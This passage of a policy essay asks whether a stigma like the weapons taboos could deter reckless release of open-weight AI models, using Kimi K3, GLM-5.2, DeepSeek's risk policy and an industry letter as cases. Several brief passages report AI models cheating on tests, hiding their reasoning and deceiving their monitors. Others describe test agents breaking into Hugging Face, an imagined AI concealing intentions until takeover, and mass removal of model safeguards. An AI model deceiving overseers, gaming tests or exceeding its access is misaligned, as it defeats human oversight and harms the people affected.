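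Others objected to condemning people rather than what they do. They argued that calling someone evil ends the conversation and is hard to take back if it turns out to be wrong. An OpenAI safety researcher, one of the people Miller wanted to shame, doubted that the tactic would work and said it did not make him want to talk to the people using it. Miller answered that a decade of polite conversation had failed to slow the companies down.

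The history of weapons mostly supports Miller's critics. Miller wrote that it was "fairly easy" to ban chemical weapons after the First World War, but a complete ban took until 1993. Chemistry also didn't become a disgraceful profession. Fritz Haber won a Nobel Prize soon after leading Germany's gas program, and people who were horrified by gas kept buying medicines and fertilizer. The reaction to GPT-4chan was similar, in that many of the researchers who condemned Kilcher built language models for a living.

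Investors have shown little sign of Miller's contagion so far. Anthropic found buyers when it sold shares to the public, even though its prospectus, according to Tom's Hardware's *Frontier AI employees alarmed*, listed "existential risks to humanity" among the risk factors.

But if blame falls on particular acts, as the critics expect, publishing a dangerous model without testing it could become one of those acts. The harder problem for campaigners is extending the blame from the person who misuses a model to the developer who released it.

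### Kimi K3

The Chinese company Moonshot's release of Kimi K3 on July 16, 2026 was a chance to see how people react when the model is among the best in the world. Fortune (2026) described it as the largest open-weight language model available. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* reports that it came close to the best American models at a fraction of the cost. Within days, so many people wanted to use Moonshot's hosted version that the company stopped accepting new subscriptions, according to Scientific American's *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race*.

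Moonshot published the full weights of Kimi K3 on July 27. The model has 2.8 trillion parameters, and anyone can download, modify and run it (Lv, 2026, *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model*). The file takes up 1.56 terabytes (Willison, 2026, *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*). Few people have a home computer that could run it, but many companies and governments have the hardware.

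Nobody involved behaved as if the release were shameful. Hugging Face, which had shut off GPT-4chan four years earlier, hosted a page counting down to the release of the weights. Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3* (2026) offered subscribers an email when the weights became public, and 230 people were waiting with almost two days to go. Willison also describes the license of the previous model, Kimi K2, which required very large commercial users to display the model's name prominently, as a developer would if it expected credit for its work.

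There was plenty of hostility in the United States, but most of it was about theft, competition and who owns the technology. The Trump administration considered sanctions against Chinese companies that it accused of stealing American research through distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a more advanced one. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, wrote that a world dominated by open-weight models could lead to "full AI communism". These complaints would apply even to a harmless Chinese model, but not to a dangerous American one whose developer had copied nobody.

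### The July letter and Amodei's reply

The American industry responded mainly by defending open weights. Twenty-five companies and organizations, including Meta, Microsoft, IBM and Hugging Face, issued a letter to policymakers on July 24, published as Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). Google and OpenAI signed over the following weekend, though both sell mostly closed models. The letter had close to 150 signatories by the end of the month, according to Hindustan Times' *Don’t close the doors on open-weight AI*. The version on Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) page had more than 270 by August 3.

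The signers argued that open weights let small firms, universities and public institutions use advanced AI without training their own models or paying the highest prices. Customers could also keep control of their data and avoid depending on one supplier. The signers conceded that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", because a developer loses control of them on release and modified copies are hard to trace. But they thought closed models were dangerous too, because attackers can break into them and they can fail in ways that outsiders never see. They argued that open models allow many people to find and repair flaws.

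They also wanted protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms", which is close to the standard Kilcher used to defend GPT-4chan. This standard works reasonably well for ordinary software faults, which a company can fix after the first complaints, but badly for a model that might help someone start an epidemic, because the harm would not be demonstrated until an epidemic had started.

Anthropic was the most conspicuous company missing from the list. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied in a statement that Anthropic published on July 27, the day Moonshot released its weights. He denied that the company had ever called for a ban on open-weight models and described those without dangerous capabilities as "a public good". He argued that banning American businesses from using Chinese models would not make anyone safer, because the people likely to attack others with AI are mostly not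 legitimate American businesses.

Amodei most feared that an authoritarian government would build the most powerful models and use them for conquest or repression. That danger would be the same whether or not the government published the weights, and he thought a model trained in secret for an army might be the worst case. His second fear was that people would misuse powerful models for cyberattacks or biological attacks. For that kind of misuse, he considered open weights riskier than closed ones because they are hard to guard or monitor and impossible to withdraw.

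He therefore asked for tighter controls on advanced chips, action against large-scale distillation, and mandatory safety tests for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed. Startups and universities with weaker models would be exempt. He disputed the letter's claim that wide access helps defenders more than attackers. In biology, he wrote, a capable model might let someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon, while producing and distributing a vaccine takes years even if everything goes well. But he wanted tests to determine how dangerous open models are, and pointed to research that might make them safer.

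This falls far short of a campaign to stigmatize releases. The best-known critic of powerful open models praised most of them and proposed a procedure for the rest. Others said even less. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights*, a blog post from August, said that nobody admitted to leading the case against open weights. According to the post, most AI safety organizations had stayed neutral, and the few whose proposals would rule out open weights treated this as collateral damage. The post was also neutral, although it said the industry expected open models to have dangerous hacking abilities within a year.

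One exception was the blogger Zvi, who titled a section of *AI #179 Part 2* "Open Weights Frontier Models Are Unsafe And Nothing Can Fix This". He argued that no law could both prevent catastrophes and let anyone publish any model they liked. But he told most of his readers that they could skip his discussion of the letter.

### Who profits from the argument

Critics of Anthropic, including the White House adviser David Sacks, accused it of using safety to protect its business. The charge is serious because Anthropic earns its money by selling access to models that only it can run, and a free model of similar quality would drive its prices down. In July it was also preparing to sell shares to the public, and investors would want to know how long those prices could last. The Hindustan Times editorial adds that Amodei's alternatives to a ban would favor whoever already owns the computing power.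 Mandatory tests cost money, chip controls keep rivals small, and a crackdown on distillation would block the cheapest way for them to catch up.

Amodei acknowledged that a ban would shield American AI companies from competition, but wrote that this "has never been my goal". His opposition to the ban is stronger evidence than his denial, because a company that cared only about keeping out cheap Chinese models should have welcomed the ban. The tests he proposed would also apply to Anthropic's own models. These points don't fully rule out a commercial motive, since a large company can afford tests more easily than a small one, and controls on chips and distillation would hurt his competitors without a ban.

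The signers had commercial interests too. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* observes that a company's position on open weights is fairly easy to predict from how it makes money. Nvidia sells chips, so it benefits when people run more models. Meta earns its money from advertising and can give models away to undercut its rivals. OpenAI and Google are harder to explain this way, because they sell closed models and signed anyway. They may have believed the argument, or wanted to avoid the criticism that Anthropic was getting.

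An argument can be correct whatever the motive behind it, and testers with no stake in the answer could find out whether a particular model helps people make weapons. Motives matter more to a campaign because they affect whom the public believes. The Stockholm petition survived its Soviet sponsorship because other people were making similar demands for their own reasons. In July 2026, most of the people who could have done the same for AI releases, and who had nothing to sell, stayed neutral.

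### Doubts inside the laboratories

In November, Anthropic and OpenAI employees began to object too. Mills (2026), citing more than two dozen sources, reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that the gap between what the companies' strongest models could do and what people could control was growing dangerously fast. According to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models*, staff were debating whether to restrict future models to internal use and whether to continue training new ones at all. Some thought they could solve the problems, while others wanted training to stop.

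They worried that because developers train models partly by rewarding them for passing tests, an advanced model may learn to cheat on the tests and get around its restrictions. Models have also increasingly concealed their reasoning, and the most advanced ones have reportedly given deceptive explanations to satisfy the people monitoring them. One researcher said that models smarter than people "will in fact be able to trick us successfully". Some employees also feared that executives would put profit ahead of safety.

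Like the scientists behind the Franck report, these insiders know things that the public does not. They could also talk to journalists, but they did so anonymously, so outsiders can't judge how senior they are or how many colleagues agree with them. The two dozen sources are a small fraction of the staff at two large companies. They described a debate, but there was no sign of a joint refusal, and nobody announced a pledge to stop work on a release.

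OpenAI responded to the concerns by saying it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow releases. A spokesperson for Anthropic said the company might "slow down or hold back even when it costs us", according to IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn*. Such statements are easy to make, but they present holding a model back as something a responsible company does, and employees and journalists can quote them later.

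Some politicians treated the report as a scandal. Representative Greg Casar of Texas wanted the public to hear directly from the employees, and Senator Brian Schatz of Hawaii called it "absolutely indefensible" to delay action until the following year. Neera Tanden, a former White House adviser, argued that companies should not release technology they can't control. Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, regarded the fears as a distraction but said that "we have to shut the labs down" if the models proved unsafe. IBTimes UK reported that Anthropic's shares fell below their initial price that morning, but one morning's trading is poor evidence that investors were ashamed of owning them, because share prices fall for many reasons.

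Tanden's rule is simple enough to become a norm. But the staff were worried mainly about models that deceive their own developers, and keeping such a model inside the company may not help, as Anthropic's spokesperson also said. A norm against reckless release would not have stopped OpenAI's agents from breaking into Hugging Face during a test in July. It would also do little about a developer that keeps a dangerous model for its own use.

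### Honor and disgrace

In Finnemore and Sikkink's terms, a norm against reckless AI release is still early in the emergence stage. Several people have proposed versions of it, but none of them leads an organization devoted to it, and they have not agreed on what to condemn. Miller would shame the whole industry, Liang and Reich condemned one man's bots, and Amodei asks for tests.

The events of July looked more like a cascade in the other direction. The number of signers grew from 25 to more than 270 in ten days, and two of the largest companies joined after first staying out. This was partly imitation, and signing a letter requires almost no sacrifice from a company. But Amodei had to explain why his company had not signed, and Finnemore and Sikkink treat such justifications as a sign of a norm. The signers also defended open weights, but mainly to prevent new restrictions, and they showed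 little embarrassment.

Publishing a powerful model therefore earns respect at present, at least among developers and the businesses that use their models. People admired this kind of sharing before AI. The July letter begins with the open-source programmers of the 1980s, who shared their code when companies wanted to keep it secret, and whose work now supports most of the internet. Campaigners against the atomic bomb had to overcome national pride and the belief that it had saved soldiers' lives, whereas campaigners against reckless release face a tradition of generosity that they would be foolish to attack as a whole, because it has done a great deal of good.

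They may not need to. The July letter defends open weights in general and recommends rigorous evaluation of models, but it does not defend publishing a highly capable model that nobody has tested for its ability to help with mass killing. Amodei thought the idea of testing all such models was "close to a consensus". If he is right, the public has not yet rejected the narrower norm against publishing these models untested, because hardly anyone has tried to shame a company for breaking it.

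## Where the comparison with weapons fails

The case for stigmatizing reckless AI release is an argument from analogy, with two premises about weapons and one about AI:

1. Stigma restrained people who were able to use or spread terrible weapons.
2. It did so under certain conditions.
3. AI release meets those conditions.

If all three claims are true, stigma could probably restrain reckless release as well. The history of weapons supports only a modest version of the claim about restraint. Nobody has proven which conditions stigma needs to work, but the weapons cases suggest six. Few actors had the capability, and they lost little by abstaining. The victims were visible, and people could tell who had harmed them. Outsiders could detect violations. Potential violators belonged to a community whose contempt hurt them. Finally, breaking the norm did not give everyone else the weapon.

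No weapons norm met all six completely:

| Condition | Nuclear use | Chemical weapons | Biological weapons | Publishing a dangerous AI model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Few capable actors | Nine states | Many states | Many states | A few companies at first, more later |
| Little lost by abstaining | Usually | Usually | Usually | Depends on the model |
| Visible, attributable victims | Yes | Visible, but governments deny blame | Often neither | Seldom so far |
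| Detectable violations | Yes | Often | Seldom | Publication yes, carelessness no |
| Contempt that hurts | Most governments | Most governments | Most governments, but not sects | Large companies more than hobbyists |
| Contained breach | Yes | Mostly | Mostly | No |

In the preliminary working paper *The Tragedy of Productivity*, Dasdan (2025) compares AI with nuclear, chemical and biological weapons on eight dimensions, such as strategic value and ease of verification, and finds AI worse on every one. But he treats chemical and biological weapons as a single category and considers both observable because they need facilities, although the Soviet Union hid a huge biological weapons program inside real medical institutes. He also compares the weapons with AI development as a whole, whereas a norm against reckless release would still let a company develop any model it liked.

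### The number of developers

The more developers who could publish a dangerous model, the more effectively a stigma has to deter each of them. Suppose each of N developers has an independent 2 percent chance of a reckless release in any year. The chance of at least one such release is 1 − (1 − 0.02)^N. That is 17 percent a year with nine developers, the same as the number of nuclear-armed states, and 64 percent with 50. Stigma would have to cut each developer's chance from 2 percent to about 0.36 percent to bring the figure for 50 developers down to 17 percent.

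These inputs are illustrative, since nobody knows the real chances, but the formula shows why a norm that works tolerably well among a few developers may fail among many. Even a small group is not safe for long, since nine developers with the same 2 percent risk would have an 84 percent chance of at least one reckless release over ten years.

Real developers do not decide independently. They use similar tests and watch what their competitors do. If they tend to overlook the same dangers, their reckless releases will cluster, so fewer years will have any, but a bad year will have several. If all 50 always err together or not at all, the chance of any reckless release in a given year is only 2 percent. If instead one release always deterred the other developers for the rest of the year, the 50 individual chances of 2 percent would add up to 100 percent, and there would be exactly one release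 every year. Imitation can also raise the individual chances, which probably exceed 2 percent after a respected competitor profits from publishing something reckless.

Stigma would also affect some developers more than others. If it worked perfectly on 40 of the 50 developers and had no effect on the other ten, the yearly chance would be 18 percent, about the same as with nine developers. But the ten who ignore a stigma are likely to be the careless ones. If each of them has a 5 percent chance, the combined yearly chance is 40 percent.

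The best reply is that very few companies can train frontier models, the most capable of their time. *AI and the A-bomb* (Klyman and Piliero, 2024) points out that training them takes large numbers of advanced chips, much as a bomb takes enriched uranium or plutonium, and that the United States and China control more than two-thirds of the world's computing power. On this view the relevant N is closer to nine than to 50. Governments can also restrict the chips. However, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) warns that export controls work only at the right chokepoints and that developers lose control of a model once they publish its weights.

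However, the number of companies with a given capability does not stay small. The International AI Safety Report found that open models were less than a year behind the best closed ones, according to WXXI News' *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'*. The number of nuclear-armed states has reached only nine in 81 years, whereas a capability that only three companies have this year may be within reach of a dozen next year. Restraint by the leading companies would then give defenders some extra months, but the companies behind the leaders would have to adopt the norm as well.

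### What a developer gives up

Most armies could do without gas because they had explosives, and the United States could do without germ weapons because it had hydrogen bombs. But a developer that withholds a model may lose customers to a competitor that publishes one. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* argues that this has already happened to American companies, because they publish open models irregularly and people who want to run and modify a model themselves increasingly start with a Chinese one.

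Unlike nerve gas, open AI models have ordinary users, who also lose something when release is restricted. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, thinks users can only truly own an AI if its weights are open, since a company can change or withdraw a hosted model at any time. The Cato Institute's *Open Source AI May Be a Solution, Not a Threat* argues that restrictions endanger innovation and liberty more than open models endanger security, and objects to the "demonization of open source".

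An open model can also be useful in an emergency. When Hugging Face investigated the July break-in by OpenAI's agents, hosted models refused to help. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), staff ran GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, on their own machines to reconstruct the attack from a log of more than 17,000 events. They finished in hours what would usually have taken days, without sending the stolen credentials in the log outside the company.

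Hugging Face's business is hosting open models, so it had a reason to tell this story, but it drew a careful conclusion. It advised defenders to have a capable model ready on their own machines and added that this was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models". According to Help Net Security's *Hugging Face breach reignites open-weights debate, raises liability questions* (2026), Nvidia went further, citing the breach when it launched an alliance to give defenders open tools as capable as the best closed ones.

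That argument works well for software, where a company can fix a flaw within days of learning about it, but poorly for biology, where, as Amodei objected, defenses take much longer. The incident is good evidence against a stigma on open weights in general, but weaker evidence against one on reckless release, because nothing in Hugging Face's account suggests that its staff needed a model that could help with mass killing. Companies that host models could also solve part of the problem by verifying defenders in advance and relaxing safeguards for them.

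A company that withholds a dangerous model also keeps more than a state that gives up a weapon. It still has the model and can sell hosted access to it, publish a weaker version, or wait until defenses improve. Thinking Machines Lab's *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026), written just after the company had published two open models, recommends releasing in stages and choosing "the most open option the evidence supports". Even the Manhattan Institute, which wants American companies to publish more, wants models to pass independent risk evaluations first. For most models, then, the narrow norm would mean a test and some delay for the developer. The burden becomes serious when a company's business depends on giving away its best model and the tests find that model dangerous.

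### Victims whom people can see

Doctors can examine the victims of a gas attack, and there are usually few suspects. Harm from AI is often harder to see. *Today's AI Threat*, in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, compares it more with nuclear winter, the gradual worldwide damage that could follow a nuclear war, than with the explosions. Its examples include disinformation and political polarization. Many people harmed in this way would never know it, and hardly anyone could trace the damage to one developer's decision to publish.

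A biological attack with an AI model's help would have obvious victims, but no such attack is publicly known. The evidence so far consists of tests and suspicious accounts, such as the Claude accounts that Anthropic banned. For terrorism more broadly, CTC Sentinel (2026) describes a pilot test in which Tech Against Terrorism asked AI models for help with preparing attacks. Almost a third of the answers gave meaningful help despite the models' safeguards. This is worrying, although the test involved no actual attacks. If hosted models also give such answers, that is a reason not to blame open weights alone.

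Even after an attack, investigators might not learn which model the attacker used, because someone who runs a model at home leaves no record with its developer. If they did find out, the developer could, with some justification, blame the attacker, whoever removed the safeguards, and the website that hosted the altered copy.

Campaigners made the public aware of the invisible harm from fallout, and they could do the same for some AI harms. AI Forensics' *Unmoderated by Design* (2026) monitored requests to image tools on Hugging Face and found that 73 percent were sexual. Of those, 83 percent tried to undress or otherwise sexualize a person. It also reports that 95 percent targeted women and 6.7 percent a minor. These victims are identifiable people, and Keck and Sikkink's theory predicts that a norm protecting them would spread easily. Such a norm might lead the public to hold developers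 and hosts responsible for what others do with a model. But the images come from a different kind of tool, and disgust at them would not necessarily extend to a language model with dangerous knowledge of virology.

### Seeing a violation

Publishing weights is easier to detect than almost anything the weapons treaties forbid. Klyman and Piliero contrast AI with nuclear technology, noting that intelligence agencies can watch reactors and centrifuges move across borders. They are right that nobody can follow a file in the same way once it has spread. But the developer announces the original release, usually with a date, a license and a list of the model's achievements, so no inspector has to enter a building to detect it.

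Outsiders cannot see whether the developer was reckless. In October 2026, the research firm SemiAnalysis counted 857 models that the nine leading Chinese AI companies had released in recent years. According to the Bulgarian news report *И в Китай се разтревожиха за безопасността*, only 3.6 percent, or about 31 of them, came with published results of safety tests. Some of the others were probably too weak to need much testing, and companies may have tested some without telling anyone. A critic who wanted to shame the careless developers could not identify them from the missing results alone.

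Open weights also allow outside verification, which the Biological Weapons Convention never provided. Anyone with enough hardware can test a published model and report what it does, whereas foreign scientists could not enter Soviet laboratories at will. These tests come too late to prevent the release, but they can expose a developer who falsely claimed that a model was safe. Companies that expect such tests have a good reason to check their safety claims before release.

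### Whose contempt matters

Few people feel ashamed when people whose values they reject condemn them. The developer of a popular tool for removing safeguards told NPR, in a report carried by WXXI News, that AI models are simply tools and that he did not want a few large companies deciding what is acceptable. He fears that if only the powerful have unrestricted models, they will stay in power forever. He is preparing to keep his tool available even if the main hosts remove models made with it. Unlike Aum Shinrikyo's leaders, he has a moral argument that many people accept.

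Campaigners would have more influence over the companies that train the original models, because those companies publish partly for the sake of their reputations. Biopreparat, a secret weapons program, had no public standing to lose until someone exposed it, whereas Moonshot advertised the release of Kimi K3 with a countdown. Dasdan counts this prestige as an obstacle, because AI developers win admiration where weapons makers would face disgrace. It is an obstacle at present, but critics can take away the admiration that developers seek by publishing.

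DeepSeek, one of the best-known Chinese developers of open models, published a policy on the risks of its models on December 3, 2026. According to Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy* (2026), the company will compare each unreleased model with other developers' models on cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. If a model is weaker than the best open models, DeepSeek can publish its weights after an ordinary safety assessment. A stronger model also needs the approval of a new ethics committee. If that model matches or exceeds the best closed models, DeepSeek will publish it only if the remaining risk is also comfortably below the company's red lines. Liu (2026), in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*, adds that DeepSeek will test models intended for open release without the safeguards that protect its hosted service,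 since the released weights don't include them.

This policy is close to the narrow norm, and it comes from a company that still defends open weights. It is unclear whether contempt influenced the decision. DeepSeek may have been anticipating regulation, since a Chinese standards committee had warned in September that the most powerful models could evade their safeguards. The policy is also easy to get around, because DeepSeek's own committee consists mainly of company staff, outside experts are optional, and records of its decisions are internal. Liu doubts that such promises will survive a conflict with commercial interests. Still, critics can now hold the company to its promises, and competitors who publish equally strong models may have to explain why they have no similar rule.

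### Copies

The most serious failure of the analogy is that a published model cannot be recalled. A nuclear attack would not give anyone else a nuclear weapon. After the chemical attack in Ghouta, inspectors could destroy most of Syria's declared chemicals, and the norm against gas recovered some of its authority. Once a developer has published a dangerous model, governments can condemn the company, fine it or close it down, but everyone who downloaded the model will still have it. Thinking Machines Lab, which publishes open models itself, calls release irreversible. This limits how much good the norm can do after a single violation, whereas the analogy's other weaknesses affect how often people break the norm.

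People already alter and copy open models on a large scale. WXXI News reported at the end of May 2026 that Hugging Face listed more than 6,000 models whose safeguards had been removed in one common way, compared with about 600 in 2024. By October the number was above 8,000. 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) used a broader definition and counted 3,471 uncensored originals on the site between January 2024 and March 2026, along with 8,164 compressed copies that run on ordinary computers. At least 1,055 people or groups made the originals, and 61 percent of these makers published only one. Production rose from about 89 originals a month to 338 after someone released a tool in late 2025 that automated the work.

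The counts depend heavily on definitions, but every count shows rapid growth. An earlier study, *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025), found 11,598 such models among more than 700,000 on Hugging Face, and found that the number of new ones rose from 42 to 872 between April 2023 and March 2025. Its total is larger than 10a Labs' count of originals even though it stops a year earlier, so the two shouldn't be combined into one trend.

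None of them measures danger. About 41 percent of the entries 10a Labs found had between 3 and 8 billion parameters, whereas Kimi K3 has hundreds of times as many. Altering the largest models is also less reliable, and CTC Sentinel's *Guardrails Under Test* notes that the attempt often makes them perform worse. Many people also have legitimate uses for an altered model, such as cybersecurity research or simulating terrorist attacks for the police. 10a Labs classified 25 percent of 1,643 applications built on such models as explicitly malicious and the rest as ambiguous.

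The strongest reply to the argument about copies is that hosts can refuse files. Hugging Face shut off access to GPT-4chan, and most people will not search obscure websites for something the main one has removed. Distribution is also concentrated. Three accounts had made 52 percent of the compressed copies in the 10a Labs study, and one of them has since disappeared from Hugging Face along with its models. But the study concludes that copies usually outlast the removal of an original, because other people have already reposted it under different names and on other sites. A host can therefore make a dangerous model much harder for casual users to find, but it can do little to stop someone who keeps looking.

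A published model also gives people less than a published weapons design would. Alexander recalls that he opposed OpenAI's original plan for openness in 2016 because he imagined that anyone with the code could become a leading AI laboratory. But training turned out to require enormous computing power, so people who download a model can use it but can't easily build a better one. Each new level of capability comes from a developer who has to decide again whether to publish, so failing to prevent one reckless release still leaves the next decision open.

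Nuclear engineers developed coded locks that prevent unauthorized people from using a warhead. The United States shared the idea with the Soviet Union, and Klyman and Piliero quote a former American official who wants an equivalent for AI. But a lock built into an open model is under the control of the person it is supposed to stop. Leaving dangerous knowledge out of the training data may work better. WXXI News mentions early research in which this reduced harmful answers about biological weapons, though it is too soon to rely on the method.

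One violation could even make later ones seem acceptable. DeepSeek's policy, for example, is least strict for models weaker than the best open ones. If a competitor recklessly published a much stronger model, DeepSeek could then publish more capable models after only an ordinary assessment. Each release is reasonable on its own, since a second copy of an available capability adds little danger, but the least careful developer ends up setting the limit for the careful ones. Under the norm against gas, by contrast, Assad's use of sarin did not make it acceptable for anyone else.

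### Waiting for the first disaster

If a breach is permanent, the norm has to work before the first serious harm. In an August 2026 post on Astral Codex Ten, Alexander doubts that this is politically possible. He argues that the public hates to prepare for a threat but reacts strongly, perhaps too strongly, once something has happened, and he cites the September 11 attacks, COVID and the Hugging Face breach. He thinks people who worry about AI should therefore use their limited political influence only on dangers where acting after the first small disaster would be too late.

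He considers a takeover by a superintelligent AI such a danger, because the AI would hide its intentions until it could win. He does not put crime with open models in this category, because although hackers might do billions of dollars of damage, governments would act long before the internet collapsed. Biological attacks frighten him more, but he notes that the median number of deaths in Wikipedia's list of such attacks by people outside governments is zero, and that classic agents such as anthrax do not scale well. He also argues that AI would make attackers twice as effective before it made them a thousand times as effective. He expects that the government would panic and "ban everything" as soon as someone killed two people in an AI-assisted anthrax attack.

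The history of weapons partly supports him. Klyman and Piliero describe nuclear governance as a response to Hiroshima and Nagasaki. The ban on atmospheric nuclear tests followed years of fallout, and Syria gave up its declared stockpile only after the chemical attack on Ghouta. The 1899 declaration on gas shells, the earliest rule made before a weapon's use, did not prevent gas warfare in 1915.

Other rules did come first. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 forbade governments to station nuclear weapons in space before any had done so. Governments banned biological weapons in 1972 although armies had hardly ever used them, and biologists turned against mirror bacteria before anyone could make one. Even the failed declaration of 1899 made the bans of the 1920s easier. Most of these early rules were possible because they required little sacrifice at the time. Alexander's claim is therefore fairly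 convincing for a measure that requires a large sacrifice, such as a ban on all open weights. It is much less convincing for a norm against publishing the most capable models untested, which even several defenders of open weights say they would not do. DeepSeek announced its policy before anyone had blamed a disaster on an open model.

Timing is a further problem, as Alexander acknowledges. Biological attacks are so rare, and AI is improving so fast, that there might be no attempt between the stage when models help a little and the stage when they help enormously. Suppose that serious attempts occur at random, once every two years on average. If the dangerous transition takes one year, the chance of no attempt during it is about 61 percent. If it takes three years, the chance is still 22 percent. These inputs are again invented, and Alexander replies that better tools would probably lead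 to more attempts and that hacking alone would alarm the public. Both replies are plausible, but if the world had seen only hacking, it might impose rules about hacking rather than biological attacks.

The warning would also have to be clear enough for people to learn the right lesson. The Hugging Face breach looked like the sort of early shock Alexander has in mind, but the attackers were closed models that OpenAI was testing with safeguards off, and within days much of the industry was citing the incident as a reason to publish more weights. A government that reacted to the first deaths could stop developers from publishing the next model. But the attacker's model would already be on thousands of other computers, along with every stronger one published in the meantime.

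## What exactly a taboo on release would forbid

People who want to prevent dangerous releases have to say which act they would condemn. They could condemn publishing any model's weights, or only those of capable models that nobody has tested for dangerous abilities. They could set a threshold of danger and condemn publishing any model above it unless its safeguards survive modification. Or they could condemn something narrower, such as publishing models with their safeguards removed or models specialized for designing pathogens.

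A good rule to back with stigma would be clear to non-experts and would sacrifice few benefits. Breaches would be easy to detect, and both defenders and critics of open release would accept the rule. None of the five candidates does well on all four counts. The ratings below are rough judgments.

| Forbidden act | Clarity to outsiders | Benefits forgone | Ease of detecting a breach | Likely agreement |
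|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publishing any open weights | Very high | Very large | Very easy | Low |
| Publishing a capable model untested | High if developers must publish results, otherwise low | Small, mostly cost and delay | Easy if developers must publish results | High |
| Publishing a model above a danger threshold without lasting safeguards | Low | Moderate now, probably growing | Hard without experts | Divided |
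| Publishing versions with safeguards removed | High | Moderate | Easy on large sites, hard elsewhere | Divided |
| Publishing models specialized for designing pathogens | High if the developer admits the purpose, otherwise low | Small if the rule stays narrow | Hard | High in principle |

A rule against all open weights would be as simple as Schelling's "no gas", but it would treat all models alike and so condemn a lot of harmless work. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) reports that Hugging Face hosted more than 200,000 text-generating models by July 2025, and that even among the ten most popular, some were about 400 times as large as others. The paper also cites an estimate that open-source software will contribute about 2.2 percent to national economies in the long run, though it acknowledges that few studies measure the value of open-weight models.

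A danger threshold would spare the harmless models. But only experts can tell whether a model has crossed it, and they often disagree.

### A function rather than an object

Campaigners against autonomous weapons have had a similar difficulty. In *How (not) to Stop the Killer Robots* (2021), the political scientists Elvira Rosert and Frank Sauer compare the campaign against these weapons with the successful ones against land mines and blinding lasers.

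A land mine is a recognizable object, and campaigners could show photographs of people who had lost limbs to one. Governments banned blinding lasers in 1995, before armies had introduced them, and the injury was easy to imagine. Autonomy, by contrast, is a function. Software could soon let almost any weapon choose and attack targets by itself, and the same weapon might use that software for one task and not the next. An autonomous drone may look exactly like a remote-controlled one, and it leaves no characteristic wound. Rosert and Sauer argue that this makes it hard to separate good weapons from bad ones, as campaigners must do to stigmatize the bad ones.

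They also think the campaign relied too heavily on the claim that machines can't tell soldiers from civilians, because better technology might make that claim false. They would rather argue that leaving decisions about life and death to machines violates human dignity. And instead of a ban, they would demand a positive duty on governments to keep meaningful human control over weapons.

Rosert and Sauer may overstate the importance of campaign strategy. Only 30 governments supported a ban on autonomous weapons in 2020. But armies around the world expected to benefit from autonomy, and a better argument might not have changed their minds.

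Their advice nevertheless applies well to AI models, because a dangerous ability is also a function. Nobody can recognize it by looking at a file of weights, and users can strengthen it later with further training. A campaign against "dangerous models" would have to defend a category with no clear boundary. It would be easier to demand that anyone who publishes a capable model first find out what it can do. This demand would also still apply as safeguards improve. One invention could disprove the claim that safeguards on open models can never work, but developers would still have a duty to check whether the invention worked on their own models.

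### GLM-5.2 and the disputed threshold

The Chinese company Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.2, the model Hugging Face later used to investigate its break-in, on June 16, 2026. *GLM-5.2 is probably the most powerful text-only open weights LLM* (Willison, 2026) reports that the model has 753 billion parameters and an MIT license, which lets people use and modify it almost freely.

SaferAI, a nonprofit that studies AI risks, gave GLM-5.2 offensive hacking tasks and biology tasks that could serve good or bad purposes. The model refused none of them, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. Claude Opus 4.7, a closed model, refused so consistently that SaferAI couldn't finish the hacking test on it. SaferAI also judged that GLM-5.2 was only a few months behind the leading closed models in both fields.

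A willing model may not be capable, and estimates of GLM-5.2's ability vary. Z.ai claimed that its coding ability was roughly between that of Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found its overall ability similar to that of GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released six months earlier. GLM-5.2 did significantly worse than Claude Opus 4.6 on a software engineering test that CAISI wrote itself so that the model could not have seen the answers in training. But the *Frontier AI Trends Report* from the British government's AI Security Institute found that it performed about as well as Opus 4.6 on narrow hacking tasks.

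If governments had set the threshold at the ability of Opus 4.6, GLM-5.2 would have been at the threshold on the British test and well below it on the American one. Both results can be right because the two tests measure different skills, but a campaigner couldn't explain this in a slogan.

GLM-5.2's performance also depends on the kind of task. Irregular's *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* tested it on tasks ranging from short technical problems to open-ended searches for flaws in real software, and it did best on the short problems. The software around a model can also change the result. eWeek's *Z.ai’s GLM-5.2 Tests the Limits of Open-Weight Cybersecurity AI* reports that GLM-5.2 solved 28 of 59 problems set by the security company Graphistry, while a Claude Opus model using Graphistry's own tools solved 35. Graphistry still called GLM-5.2 the first open model it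 would recommend for security work of nearly frontier quality, according to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026).

Whether this release would violate the taboo depends on which rule is adopted. It would break a rule against all open weights, but experts disagree about whether it would break a threshold rule. A rule against removing safeguards wouldn't apply to Z.ai. Under a testing rule, the answer depends on what Z.ai did before publishing. The Next Web reports that the company published no safety framework for the model and did not answer journalists' questions, which doesn't prove that the model was untested. But if developers were expected to publish their test results, failing to do so would itself be a violation, and critics wouldn't have to guess what had happened inside the company.

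### A coding model that can also hack

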